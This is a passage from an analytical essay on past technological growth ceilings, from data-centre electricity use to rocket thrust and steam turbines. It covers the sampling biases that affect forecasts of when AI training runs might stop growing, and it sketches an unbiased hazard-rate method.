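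Electricity use can start to grow again even if demand for computing does not speed up. Computing work grew by 26 percent a year between 2010 and 2018, and efficiency improved at nearly the same rate. If efficiency had improved by only 10 percent a year, electricity use would have grown by 15 percent a year (1.26/1.10 ≈ 1.15).

AI then added a use that needed far more power per server. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres used 58 TWh in 2014, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Growth averaged 18 percent a year from 2018 to 2023. Servers with AI chips account for much, though not all, of the increase. As with household lighting, people had still wanted more of the service while electricity use was flat.

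The four cases show how differently a ceiling can end.

| Ceiling | How long it lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Since 2004, with slow growth | A new design, which suited a new use |
| Rocket thrust | 55 years | New payloads, a private buyer and later a reusable design |
| Power of public supercomputers | Still in place | New buyers built larger machines elsewhere |
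| Data-centre electricity worldwide | About 8 years | A new use, as earlier efficiency gains ran out |

### What a fair sample would need

These cases don't give the probability that AI training runs will stop growing, since power plants, airliners and lighting were included because something about them stopped growing. Five technologies whose largest units stopped growing would be half of all comparable technologies if there had been ten, but only 5 percent if there had been a hundred. The five examples can't show which share is right, because they leave out the technologies that kept growing.

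The ceilings that later gave way are also a biased sample, in the opposite direction. Clock speed and rockets are well known partly because something dramatic happened after the pause, so they cannot show how often pauses end. The choice of cases can easily decide the answer, even among ships. The largest oil tanker ever built dates from around 1980. Container ships, however, have grown from 58 containers on the first modern one in 1956 to the equivalent of more than 24,000 standard containers on the largest today.

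Wilson replied to this objection that the study had excluded no technology in advance. But it required usable data, a capacity that could be expressed in megawatts, and growth that had begun to level off. Wilson accepts that the findings therefore apply best to mature technologies that succeeded.

To build a fair sample, a researcher would have to choose technologies without regard to outcome. The sample could include every technology whose largest unit had grown at least tenfold in 20 years by a fixed date, such as 1960. The researcher would have to define the unit in advance, because a coal station and a coal turbine give different answers. They would also need to define stopping, for example as growth of less than 10 percent over ten years. Technologies that were still growing would stay in the sample.

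The researcher could then divide the number of stops by the total number of years in which a technology could have stopped. In an invented example, if 20 technologies grew for an average of 40 years each and 10 of them stopped, the rate would be 10/800, or 1.25 percent a year. The chance of a stop within five years would then be about 6 percent. This method uses the technologies that kept growing as well as those that stopped.

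The same approach would work for estimating how long ceilings last. Coal units have been near their present size for 54 years, but that ceiling has not ended, so 54 years is only a minimum. The estimate would be too low if it left out such cases and too high if it treated them as permanent.

Even a fair sample would contain less information than its size suggests. Coal units, reactors and supersonic airliners all ran into trouble in the 1970s, partly for the same economic reasons, so they should not count as three independent cases.

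Calendar years may also be a poor way to compare a pause in AI with a pause in steam turbines. The largest steam units had grown by 8–9 percent a year, so a 20-year halt left them at about a fifth of the size they would have reached if that growth had continued. For AI training runs growing 5x a year, a one-year halt would have the same effect.
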